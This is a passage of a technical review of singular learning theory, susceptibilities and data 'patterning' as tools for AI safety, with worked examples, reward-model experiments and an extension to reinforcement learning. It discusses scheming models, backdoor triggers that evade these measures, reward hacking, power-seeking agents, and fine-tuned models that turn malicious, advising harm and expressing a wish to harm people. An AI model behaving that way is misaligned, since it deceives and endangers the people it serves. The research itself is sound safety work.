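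They then compared two measurements of each component across training. The geometric one was the Fisher trace, which measures how sharply the model's predictions change when the component's weights move slightly in random directions. The causal one was how much the predictions changed when they ablated the component. They computed the rank correlation between the changes in the two measurements from one checkpoint to the next, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median over the 144 components was 0.51, where 1 would mean that the two sets of changes had the same order of size and 0 would mean no relationship.

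Most of this agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal measurements with the median for all components, the correlation was still 0.50. It was 0.26 when they used the measurements of another component chosen at random. The Fisher trace therefore roughly indicates when components in general are gaining or losing influence, but it is much less useful for detecting which one is changing.

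#### What the geometry missed

A second geometric measure, closer to what the LLC measures, counts the directions in which a component's weights cannot move freely. This count was more specific to each component. Its changes correlated with changes in causal effect at 0.47 for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those in it.

A mechanism can become more powerful without using more weights. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a component has a single weight w, trained to equal 1, and the loss is ½s²(w − 1)². The LLC is 1/2 for any nonzero s, but ablating the component by setting w to 0 raises the loss by 0.5 nats when s = 1 and by 50 nats when s = 10. A dangerous circuit that was weak when it formed could likewise grow stronger without changing its LLC.

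Measuring the geometry of single components also revealed little about components that compensate for each other. At step 32,000, ablating all eight heads in the first layer together lowered the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80, while the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to 0.08. Changes in the heads' total Fisher trace were nearly uncorrelated (0.03) with changes in the effect of ablating them together.

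This can happen, for example, when the output is a + b − ab and both weights are 1. The output is then 1, and it stays at 1 if either weight is set to 0, but falls to 0 if both are. If one weight is held at 1, the other has no effect, so its LLC is 0. Only varying both together gives the correct LLC of 1/2. Researchers could measure groups of components instead, but 144 components form about 3.8 trillion groups of eight.

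At the final checkpoint, the estimated LLCs and causal effects of the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 on artificial bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. For natural text, the researchers had not identified the circuit and had only 177 positions to score.

One geometric measure, the gain Fisher, did much better. It measures how sensitive the predictions are to a slight scaling of the component's output, and its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in causal effect. This agreement is unsurprising, because scaling an output down slightly is a weak form of ablation. The gain Fisher is therefore a convenient measure of a component's influence, but the result is not much evidence for singular learning theory.

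#### The trouble with standard sampling

The usual LLC estimator relies on its added noise leaving the weights close to their trained values. Ji and colleagues tested this with the standard software's settings, and none of their 48 sampling runs ended with the model's predictions still about the same. The weights had typically moved by three to seven times their normal magnitude, depending on the step size. With the smaller step size, the estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, although a true LLC is never negative. The sampler had in effect trained the model further on the small set of test strings, so the loss fell below its starting value.

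The researchers had also run a sweep of every component with different settings, and in that sweep the noise left the model predicting closing brackets little better than chance. At the final checkpoint, the full model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, close to the 10.83 it would get by choosing at random from its vocabulary of 50,304 tokens.

A stronger pull towards the trained weights doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the weights within about 5 percent of their normal magnitude required a localization strength γ of around 700,000, and at that strength the estimate mostly reflects the pull.

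Ji and colleagues instead defined a region in which the predictions barely changed and sampled within it. Ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the resulting estimate, and the correction for more complicated geometry was typically about 0.03 percent. They also found no clear gap between constrained and free directions, so the count of constrained directions kept rising as they made the measurement more sensitive and never settled on a definite LLC. This supports Vaintrob's view that such estimates describe how a network responds to noise of a certain size.

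The faulty samples still tracked the long-term growth of one representation that the bracket task needs, with a correlation of 0.46. But the correlation for changes between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to identify when something formed.

The study covers one model and one artificial task, and it doesn't show that sampling failed in the earlier experiments on models with a few million parameters. But anyone who reports an LLC for a billion-parameter model should now also report how much the sampling changed the model's predictions.

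### Working out what has formed

A change can be detected without being understood, as happened with the fifth stage of the small language model. The LLC curve marked off the stage, but Hoogland and colleagues found nothing significant happening during it. Wang and colleagues describe the model as converging in this stage, although their measurements of single heads kept changing. Later work found that the model has some structure for counting spaces, which was also still developing in the fifth stage, and nobody has fully explained how that structure works.

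The best example of a discovery is the multigram circuit. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that need not be adjacent, such as an opening and a closing bracket. Wang and colleagues measured the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams. The LLCs of a group of first-layer heads fell from the third stage on. This was surprising, because ablations indicated that these heads mainly predicted multigrams throughout training.

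The researchers guessed that the first-layer heads were shifting from processing simple patterns to supporting the second layer's processing of harder ones. They tested this by altering only the information that passed from those heads to one second-layer head. Late in training, the alteration made the model worse at closing nested brackets. The researchers had used the geometry to decide where to look, then used interventions to identify what the heads were doing.

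The same approach might not reveal a dangerous structure. Wang and colleagues learned what many of the heads did by finding the text on which ablating them did the most damage. If a structure causes harm only after release, this method would find only whatever useful work it does in training. A schemer's planning ability, for example, would look like ordinary planning.

False alarms would be another problem, since most new structures are harmless. Measuring 144 components at 154 checkpoints, in a model far smaller than today's leading ones, gives 22,176 results. If 1 percent of them were false alarms, researchers would have about 220 to investigate.

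No published study, including the closest work from 2026, has yet used these methods to find a dangerous structure that researchers did not already know to look for. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) draws on singular learning theory to detect unusual processing inside a network. Its tests use backdoors, which are deliberately planted hidden triggers, because these provide a known mechanism to look for. *SimHack* (2026) predicts when a model will start reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored. Reward hacking is a real safety problem, but researchers have to define it in advance so that they can count it.

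### Time to act

*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should study training because doing so lets them intervene while a model is still changing. They could stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint or change the data. Each requires a timely warning, but a plateau in the LLC curve is hard to recognize until the curve has started to move again. The third stage of the small language model lasted only 2,000 steps. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, as in most of Pythia-1B's training, only two or three would fall within a stage that short.

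Some evidence about timing is encouraging. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three models with about a billion parameters each and could identify most of the circuit for one ability after 0.3 to 2 percent of training. In a 100-day run, that would be within the first two days. But the ability was simple, and the researchers had picked it beforehand. Deception would probably appear much later, because it requires a model to understand its own situation.

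Other signals may give earlier warnings than the LLC. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes work on fine-tuning in which the size of the gradient peaked well before the model's behaviour changed. *SimHack* uses runs that need less compute to make its forecasts before the main training run begins. It also shows that forecasts can't rely on the starting model alone, because the same model can begin reward hacking at very different times if developers change the learning rate or the order of the prompts.

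Most developmental research has not tried to give such warnings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes the field as mainly about understanding how behaviours develop, and treats forecasting and controlling them as a separate area.

Carroll and colleagues' transformers would have kept the general solution if a warning had prompted someone to stop training when the loss on new tasks was lowest. The researchers found that point by testing the transformers on new tasks. Developers have no equivalent test for a model that behaves well whenever they examine it, so the warning would have to come from the model's internal structure.

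## Reading and shaping structure through its response to data

Researchers can find out what a component does by removing it or by estimating how it would respond to a slight change in the training data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from physics to estimate this response without retraining the network.

### Response and fluctuation

A weak magnetic field makes a piece of iron slightly more magnetized, and the iron's magnetic susceptibility is the size of that response per unit of field. Physicists can also calculate the susceptibility without applying a field, from how much the magnetization fluctuates by itself. At a given temperature, larger fluctuations mean a larger response, because a magnetization that fluctuates easily is also easy for a field to shift.

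For a network, the posterior around the trained weights corresponds to the fluctuating iron, and a small change in the data corresponds to the field. If q is the training distribution and q′ is another source of data, such as computer code, the changed distribution is

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

where h is small. The susceptibility χ of an observable φ is then

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

with the derivative taken at h = 0. Here ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the posterior, and ΔL is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. Cov is the covariance under the original posterior, and n and β mean the same as in the LLC estimator.

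The two sides are equal because changing the data multiplies the posterior weight of each parameter setting by a factor proportional to e^(−nβhΔL). Settings with an unusually high ΔL lose weight. If φ tends to be high at those settings, its average falls.

For a component such as an attention head, Baker and colleagues use an observable that measures how much the overall loss rises when only that component's weights change. The observable's average is closely related to the component's LLC, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that LLC changes as the data shift. They estimate the susceptibility with the same noisy sampling as the LLC, and they can reuse one set of samples for many changes to the data, including giving more weight to a single token in its context.

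Suppose a network has two components, A and B, with one weight each, and trains on equal amounts of prose and code. Moving A's weight by a raises the loss on prose by 2a², and moving B's weight by b raises the loss on code by 2b². The overall loss therefore rises by a² + b², and the observables are a² for A and b² for B. With nβ = 50, a and b each have variance 0.01. For a shift towards prose, ΔL = a² − b², and its covariance with a² is 0.0002. The full set of susceptibilities is:

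| Component | More prose | More code |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.0002 | +0.0002 |
| B | +0.0002 | −0.0002 |

After a shift of h towards prose, the average of a² is exactly 0.01/(1 + h). For h = 0.1, this is 0.0091, while the formula predicts 0.0090.

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the component helps predict that kind of data, and a positive value as a sign that it works against the prediction. Positive values need care, because in the example A has a positive susceptibility to code only because more code means less prose, even though A has no effect on code.

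### What the measurements recovered

Baker and colleagues applied this to the 3-million-parameter language model with 16 attention heads that earlier work had divided into developmental stages. They measured each head's susceptibility to many thousands of tokens in context, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in the results. (The worked example has only one pattern, which pairs prose versus code with A versus B.)

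One pattern accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. It mostly reflects whether the heads as a group favour or oppose a token, which was a new finding about the model. The second pattern paired repeated token sequences with the induction circuit, which researchers already knew about. The method therefore found a real mechanism without researchers specifying which heads to look for, although the evidence for it was in the small share of the variance that the first pattern did not explain.

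Baker and colleagues found that the susceptibilities correlated only very weakly with each token's loss and with the change in that loss after ablating the head. This shows that susceptibilities contain information that these simpler measurements miss. It also means that a large susceptibility is not evidence that the model needs that head to predict that token.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues turned the same measurements into a map. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and the UMAP algorithm places tokens with similar values close together. As the induction circuit formed, repeated sequences separated from the other tokens on the map. The map also revealed a previously unnoticed structure in the model for counting spaces. It appeared as a "spacing fin" of spaces and line breaks, arranged by how many others came just before them. Similar maps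 appeared in all four training runs. Because UMAP can distort distances and densities, they relied on large features that they could confirm in the original susceptibilities.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) later tested the fin by changing the training data. When they shortened long runs of spaces to a single space, the fin broke up. When they inserted runs of up to 50 closing braces, a similar fin grew for delimiters. This is good evidence that the fin reflects a pattern in the data and isn't produced by the mapping algorithm.

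In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups automatically. They measured the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, and linked each token to those with the most similar susceptibilities. They then searched for sets of tokens with many links inside the set and few leading out of it, and found 510 clusters.

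The clusters depend on a token's role as well as its identity. An asterisk used for multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. Gordon and colleagues explain this by breaking the data down into statistical patterns, each of which produces its own response in the model. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should then have similar susceptibilities.

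To see how much of this was already known, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature found in the larger Pythia-70M. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the match rate, because each token belongs to at most one cluster but can activate several features. The other 251 clusters could be discoveries, errors, or features that the comparison missed.

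The clusters also held together when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But searching those larger models from scratch produced fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Larger models have presumably learned more patterns, so the method may lose resolution as models grow.

### A test with known answers

With language models, researchers can only compare susceptibilities with other imperfect methods. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) tested susceptibilities on simple machines whose workings are completely known. Each machine reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between five internal states, then accepts or rejects it. They studied 38,019 machines that all correctly accepted the test strings containing an A or a 0 and rejected the others.

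These machines gave the same answers in different ways. Some used separate intermediate states for strings they would accept and strings they would reject, while others used the same states for both. Snikkers and colleagues proved that this kind of separation forces certain blocks of the susceptibility table to contain at most two independent patterns. In their experiments, the converse also held: whenever some division of the states made the blocks this simple, the machine used separate states for the two kinds of string.

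This is the best evidence that susceptibilities can reveal how a system computes its answers as well as which answers it gives. It is still far from interpreting an unfamiliar network. Snikkers and colleagues knew which property they were looking for, and they had only four divisions to check because there were two intermediate states, whereas 100 states would give about 10³⁰.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

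If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will affect a network's structure, researchers can also run the calculation backwards. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Leaving out constant factors, the predicted change in the observables is dμ = χ dh, where dh lists the changes in the data. For a desired change dμ, they choose

dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the pseudoinverse of the susceptibility matrix. It gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired effect, to a first approximation.

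In the example with two components, suppose we want the average of a² to fall by 0.001 and the average of b² to rise by 0.001. By the formula, we would need to increase the share of prose from 50 to 55 percent. No mixture will make both averages fall, because more prose always means less code.

Wang and Murfet first used patterning to control the induction circuit. They found the tokens most closely tied to it and multiplied their weight in the training loss by 0, 2 or 4. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. Higher weights made them form sooner, and models trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. Anyone who knew what induction heads do could have predicted the direction of these effects, but the method identified the right tokens from the model's responses. Removing the tokens also changed how the model responded to word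 endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly targeted.

#### Choosing between two algorithms

A second experiment is closer to the alignment problem. The task was to decide whether a string of parentheses is properly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not properly nested. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned.

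Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of networks that had learned each rule. They looked for examples that made one rule more complex relative to the other, then generated more examples of the same kind, all of which both rules classify correctly. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 percent |
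| With examples chosen to favour counting | 0.4 percent |
| With examples chosen to favour nesting | 49.7 percent |

Both changes moved networks in the intended direction, but pushing them towards the cruder rule was much easier. All 100 networks learned to count when the data was changed to favour counting, while many still failed to learn nesting when it was changed to favour nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the examples favouring counting had a larger effect because they were rarer in the original data.

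The theory also got part of the explanation wrong. It predicted that the examples favouring nesting would raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, they lowered the LLC of both solutions, with a larger drop for nesting. The difference between the two LLCs still moved in the predicted direction, which may be why the intervention worked, but the result supports the theory less strongly than if it had predicted both changes correctly.

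### The 9-billion-parameter reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied patterning to reward models' bias towards long or heavily formatted answers. They trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on 74,508 pairs of answers and tested it on the RM-Bench benchmark. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is the better one in the benchmark's "Easy" comparisons and the worse one in its "Hard" comparisons, so a biased model does badly on the Hard ones.

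Their observables were the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They estimated how each training pair affected these losses, then calculated new weights for the pairs, intended to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two. Some pairs received negative weights, which they implemented by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. They later tried a more detailed target with 15 losses, three for each of five subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

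| Test | Original | Three losses | Fifteen losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming, Easy | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The gain on Hard comparisons was about as large as the best result from SteerRM, a rival method that needs no retraining. Reweighting the pairs by length alone did much worse, so the susceptibilities captured more than length.

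The three-loss version made the model much worse at judging requests that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to help, and it is usually longer than a refusal. Wang and colleagues suspected that the new weights had suppressed training pairs that favour helping over refusing. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining removed about two-thirds of the damage, which is strong evidence for this explanation.

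The weights also worked on other models without any new measurements. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family and by 13.6 points in one with 27 billion, but by only 2.8 points in a model from a different family. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the original measurements, which took about 2,000 hours of computing time on high-end processors.

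Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define their goal and to measure success, which weakens the benchmark evidence. RewardBench 2 is a better check, but they consulted it when choosing their targets, so it wasn't a true held-out test.

More importantly for interpretability, the observables were all losses on a benchmark, and the calculation included no attention heads or circuits. The study shows that susceptibilities can guide a useful change in behaviour at this scale, but nobody had to understand the reward model's mechanisms to make it.

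### How close this comes to mechanisms

Susceptibilities are more specific than most macroscopic quantities. Unlike a scaling law, which describes many networks, they describe one trained network and can show which of its components respond to which data. They also follow from a theory of learning, so researchers can use them to predict the results of retraining. The parentheses experiment is encouraging because researchers influenced which of two algorithms the networks learned, even though both performed equally well on the training data.

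But a person or another model still has to work out what a component computes from its response to data. Gordon and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to label their clusters and reviewed the labels by hand. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90 percent of the tokens. This kind of labeling works well for themes like months of the year or closing brackets, but it would be harder for a structure whose purpose becomes clear only in situations that the data don't contain.

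Linear response is also reliable only for small changes. In the worked example, the formula predicts that moving from 50 to 90 percent prose will raise the average of b² from 0.010 to 0.018, but the true value is 0.050. The error could be larger in real networks, because a large change in data might favour a completely different solution that sampling near the trained weights never reaches. Wang and colleagues were already working well outside the range where the theory guarantees accuracy, and they describe their success there as an empirical finding.

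Another limitation of susceptibilities is that they predict how the posterior would change if the training data changed, whereas a deployed model usually keeps the same weights and receives new inputs. A dangerous response to one of those inputs need not be related to how the model would respond to retraining.

The usual observable can miss a hidden trigger. Like the LLC, it depends only on the training loss, so it is always zero for a component that affects the output only on inputs absent from training. The component's susceptibility is then zero even when the change to the data adds the triggering input. Researchers could instead use the loss on that input as their observable, but they would have to know the trigger first.

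The sampling is another source of doubt. Wang and colleagues say they lack good theoretical control over how their samples relate to the true posterior, and Ji and colleagues found serious sampling failures in a model with only a billion parameters. Retraining partly answers this concern. If the estimated susceptibilities had been mostly noise, the new weights would probably not have reduced the bias, and certainly not in three models of different sizes. So the estimates contain useful information, even if they measure the posterior inaccurately.

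Patterning may have an advantage against deceptive alignment because it doesn't rely on exposing mistakes that a schemer would never make in training. The parentheses experiment changed which solution networks learned using only examples that both solutions got right. In principle, the same approach could make scheming less likely without anyone having to detect it. But to calculate which examples to add, Wang and Murfet needed trained networks of both kinds, which they told apart by testing them on the omitted strings. To use the method against scheming, developers would need a schemer and an aligned model that they could already tell apart.

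## Extending the theory to reinforcement learning and post-training

Watanabe's theorems describe learning that has reached a kind of equilibrium. They assume that training examples come independently from one fixed distribution, and that the starting point eventually matters little because the prior's effect on the free energy stays bounded. Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant or agent, does not fit these assumptions.

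In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data. If an agent tries the rewarded action in 1 percent of episodes, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains about 10 successes. Once training has raised the rate to 50 percent, the same size batch contains about 500. The distribution of the data therefore changes with the weights, and each batch depends on earlier ones.

Post-training also starts from an already trained model and usually stops early, because developers want to keep most of what the model knows. A theory that applies only in the limit where the starting model no longer affects the result therefore describes a situation developers try to avoid.

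### Penalised reward as a Bayesian update

One common form of post-training has a Bayesian description that keeps the starting model in view. Developers reward the model for good answers but penalise it for moving away from the starting model. If π₀ is the starting model's distribution over answers and π is the new one, training maximises

average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and is unrelated to the inverse temperature in the LLC estimator. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible distribution is

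π(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for answer x and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and this distribution, which is smallest when the two are equal. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of actions, so the result covers agents as well as single answers.

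Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt. The last three columns give the best distribution for different penalties.

| Answer | Reward | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 40% | 13% | below 0.01% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 39% | 35% | 0.02% |
| C | 2 | 5% | 21% | 52% | 99.98% |

With no penalty, the best policy always gives answer C. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

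The formula also shows how flaws in the starting model survive training. Two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds from the starting model, whatever the penalty. Suppose C is a piece of code, and one in a thousand copies contains a flaw that the reward model cannot detect. After training with β = 0.5, one in a thousand copies of C is still flawed, but the model gives C about ten times as often, so flawed code rises from 1 in 20,000 answers to about 1 in 1,900.

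This is only a partial exception to the mismatch between theory and post-training. The update applies to answers, not weights, so it involves no LLC and doesn't show which internal structure produces the answers. It also describes the optimum, which training may not reach and the network may be unable to represent. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in earlier experiments. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty makes little practical difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. The penalty yields more proxy reward but no more true reward.

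### A posterior over policies

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. It appeared in January 2026, and the November revision corrects an error in one of the main assumptions.

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. An episode's return is its total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The regret G(w) of a policy with weights w is the best achievable average return minus the policy's own. Elliott and colleagues put regret where Watanabe has loss, which gives a generalised posterior:

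p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nβG_n(w))

Here φ is the prior, n is the number of episodes, β is again an inverse temperature, and G_n is an estimate of the regret from those episodes.

Estimating the regret is awkward because the episodes came from other policies, such as earlier versions of the agent. Elliott and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would be more likely to produce:

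G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τ_i) / q_{w_i}(τ_i)] g(τ_i)

In this formula τ_i is an episode, w_i is the setting of the weights that produced it, and q is the probability of the episode under each policy. g(τ_i) is how far the episode's return fell short of the best average return from the same starting situation. For example, suppose an old policy went left and right equally often in 100 one-step episodes, and going right returns 1 less than going left. For a new policy that goes right 10 percent of the time, the formula multiplies the shortfall of each of the 50 rightward episodes by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimated regret is 50 × 0.2/100 = 0.1, which is the correct value, obtained without running the new policy.

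The main theorem says that, near a suitable local minimum w₀ of the regret, and with β = 1,

F_n ≈ nG_n(w₀) + λ ln n

where λ is the LLC of the regret. This is Watanabe's formula with regret in place of loss, and it leads to the same contest between simplicity and performance. The posterior switches from a simple policy to a better but more complex one when

n / ln n = (difference in LLC) / (difference in regret)

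After a million episodes, the left side is about 72,000. The posterior would then still put more weight on a policy whose regret is 0.001 higher if its LLC is lower by more than 72. Elliott and colleagues predict that real agents will show a similar pattern, with sudden drops in regret as the LLC rises.

### Three phases in a gridworld

To test the prediction, they trained agents in an 11-by-11 grid. The agent controls a mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted by 2 percent for each extra step. In the main experiment, the cheese is in the top-left corner in about 40 percent of episodes and in a random square in the rest. This is a milder version of the coin game because the agent sometimes sees the goal elsewhere. There are only 14,520 possible situations, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

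The agents, convolutional networks that started from random weights, usually passed through three phases.

| Phase | Policy | Average estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Take a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

At each switch, regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose sharply, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The averages come from 25 runs, of which 23 showed all three phases. They chose the training settings to make two switches as common as possible, and at some other settings the agents skipped phase 2.

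The LLC rises as regret falls, but the researchers rejected a linear relationship between the two with a statistical test, which is evidence that the LLC isn't just regret on another scale. They also found that the LLC declined slowly late in phase 3 while the policy stayed almost the same, which suggests that training was finding simpler ways to represent that policy.

The most interesting result for safety comes from estimating the LLC only on episodes with the cheese in the corner. Agents in phases 2 and 3 both perform perfectly on these episodes, so regret is the same whether the agent seeks the corner or the cheese. Yet the LLC often showed a spike or a sudden change in slope when the agent switched between phases. This is promising evidence that geometry can reveal a change of goal on inputs where behaviour is the same. But these estimates varied much more within and between runs, and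 the researchers already knew when each switch had happened.

The size of the estimates also calls for caution. The sampler used nβ = 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means that the noise raised average regret by 0.329, about a third of the maximum possible return of 1. Such an estimate describes the response to fairly large disturbances and may be far from the limit in which Watanabe defined the coefficient. Regret also has an upper bound, unlike an ordinary loss, so a policy that is already poor has less room to get worse.

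#### When the switches happen

Elliott and colleagues could predict the time from phase 1 to phase 2 fairly well with a formula fitted to their runs:

−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ)

Here α is the share of episodes with a random cheese location, and γ is the discount factor. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the formula gives about 990 training steps. The largest error was about 9 percent, but the researchers did not report testing the formula on new settings.

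The theorem is much less useful for predicting when the transition happens. When the cheese is in the corner and the mouse starts beside the top or left wall, a phase 1 agent wastes about half its moves bumping into the wall. These episodes alone make its regret at least 0.006 higher than that of a phase 2 agent. With the estimated LLCs, the formula puts the crossover at no more than about 200,000 episodes. The agents saw at least 9,600 episodes per training step, so they passed that number within about 21 steps, not 990.

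This does not refute the theorem, because the number of episodes an agent has seen need not correspond to n. The unit of reward is also arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy and the true LLC unchanged but divides n/ln n at the crossover by 10. Elliott and colleagues claim to predict only the pattern of the switches, and their experiment supports that.

### What the theorem assumes

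The theorem requires that no episode can return more than the best average return from the same starting situation. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy, but it fails when returns depend on chance. For example, if the best option is a gamble that has a 10 percent chance of returning 10 and otherwise returns nothing, the best average return is 1, but a winning episode returns 10. A language model that writes answers for a fixed automatic checker could come close to meeting the requirement, since each new token has a predictable effect on the text, but an agent that browses the web or negotiates with people would not.

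The assumption that the model contains an optimal policy is also strong. No existing language model can give the best possible answer to every prompt. Even in the gridworld the assumption holds only approximately, because the network never gives an action a probability of exactly 1. The network's units are also not smooth enough for the theorem. These departures may be harmless, but they mean the experiment tests only an analogy with the theorem.

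For suboptimal local minima, the theorem also requires a limit on how much the estimated regret can vary between episodes. Researchers have to verify this condition case by case. The requirement matters for safety because most of the policies that worry Elliott and colleagues are suboptimal.

Finally, the theorem takes the policies that generated the data as given. In real training, each policy results from the episodes before it, and an agent that never tries a good action may never learn its value. The theorem allows data from many policies but leaves out this feedback. Importance sampling also becomes unreliable over long episodes. If an episode contains 64 actions, each with probability 0.5 under the old policy and 0.9 under the new one, its weight is about 2 × 10¹⁶. Elliott and colleagues avoided this problem in their LLC estimates by generating new episodes at every sampling step.

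### What it implies for safety

Elliott and colleagues argue that training can favor a simpler policy over a better one until there is enough data, and that the two may pursue different goals. This differs from the common assumption that training gradually refines a policy, so that an early version is a rougher copy of the final one. If they had stopped a typical run after 2,000 steps, the agent would have headed for the corner instead of the cheese. They argue that reward models may learn "longer answers are better" for the same reason. They also suggest that an agent trained in many environments might acquire resources in all of them, because this is simpler than learning a separate strategy for each.

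The gridworld results directly support the first of these claims. The argument about reward models is plausible and fits the length bias that Wang and colleagues reduced by patterning, but it does not depend on the new theorem. The suggestion about resources is speculative, since nobody has measured the LLC of such a policy or its alternatives.

More episodes eventually favour the policy with lower regret, as they did in the gridworld. But neither adding episodes nor moving the coin more often would count against a schemer that earns as much reward as an aligned agent.

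### Emergent misalignment

In supervised fine-tuning, developers fix the examples in advance, which removes the problem of self-generated data. The starting model still matters a great deal, as emergent misalignment shows. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice and expressed a wish to harm people. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models did not show this effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

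The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be harmful". *Follow the Gradient* reports other researchers' argument that the broad solution has lower loss, is more stable and had more influence during pre-training. This resembles the free-energy comparison, with accuracy and perhaps simplicity both favouring the broad rule. But stability is only loosely related to the LLC, and none of the emergent misalignment studies described here estimated the LLC of either solution. Ji and colleagues list applications of singular learning theory to language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to the 9-billion-parameter reward model, but most of the models in the emergent misalignment studies are larger.

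The effect depends strongly on the starting model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models trained on insecure code became misaligned in both runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more, although this could reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

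Researchers can predict which prompts will bring out the misbehaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the starting model's internal activity on 822 prompts and on the harmful training data, then measured how far each prompt's activity was from the training data's average. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to produce more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

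This is a forecast from a summary quantity, since Li and colleagues could calculate the distances before fine-tuning began. The correlation overstates how well the distance predicts behaviour on single prompts, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer. The distance predicts where misbehaviour will appear after training on data known to be harmful, but not whether a new dataset is harmful or when the model's behaviour will change.

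### Did anything give a warning?

Some researchers have looked for a phase transition in emergent misalignment, and for an order parameter, a quantity that takes clearly different values before and after the transition. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues made the search easier by freezing the model and training only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition fully described by two vectors. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner's team found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, with a visible change in the direction of training.

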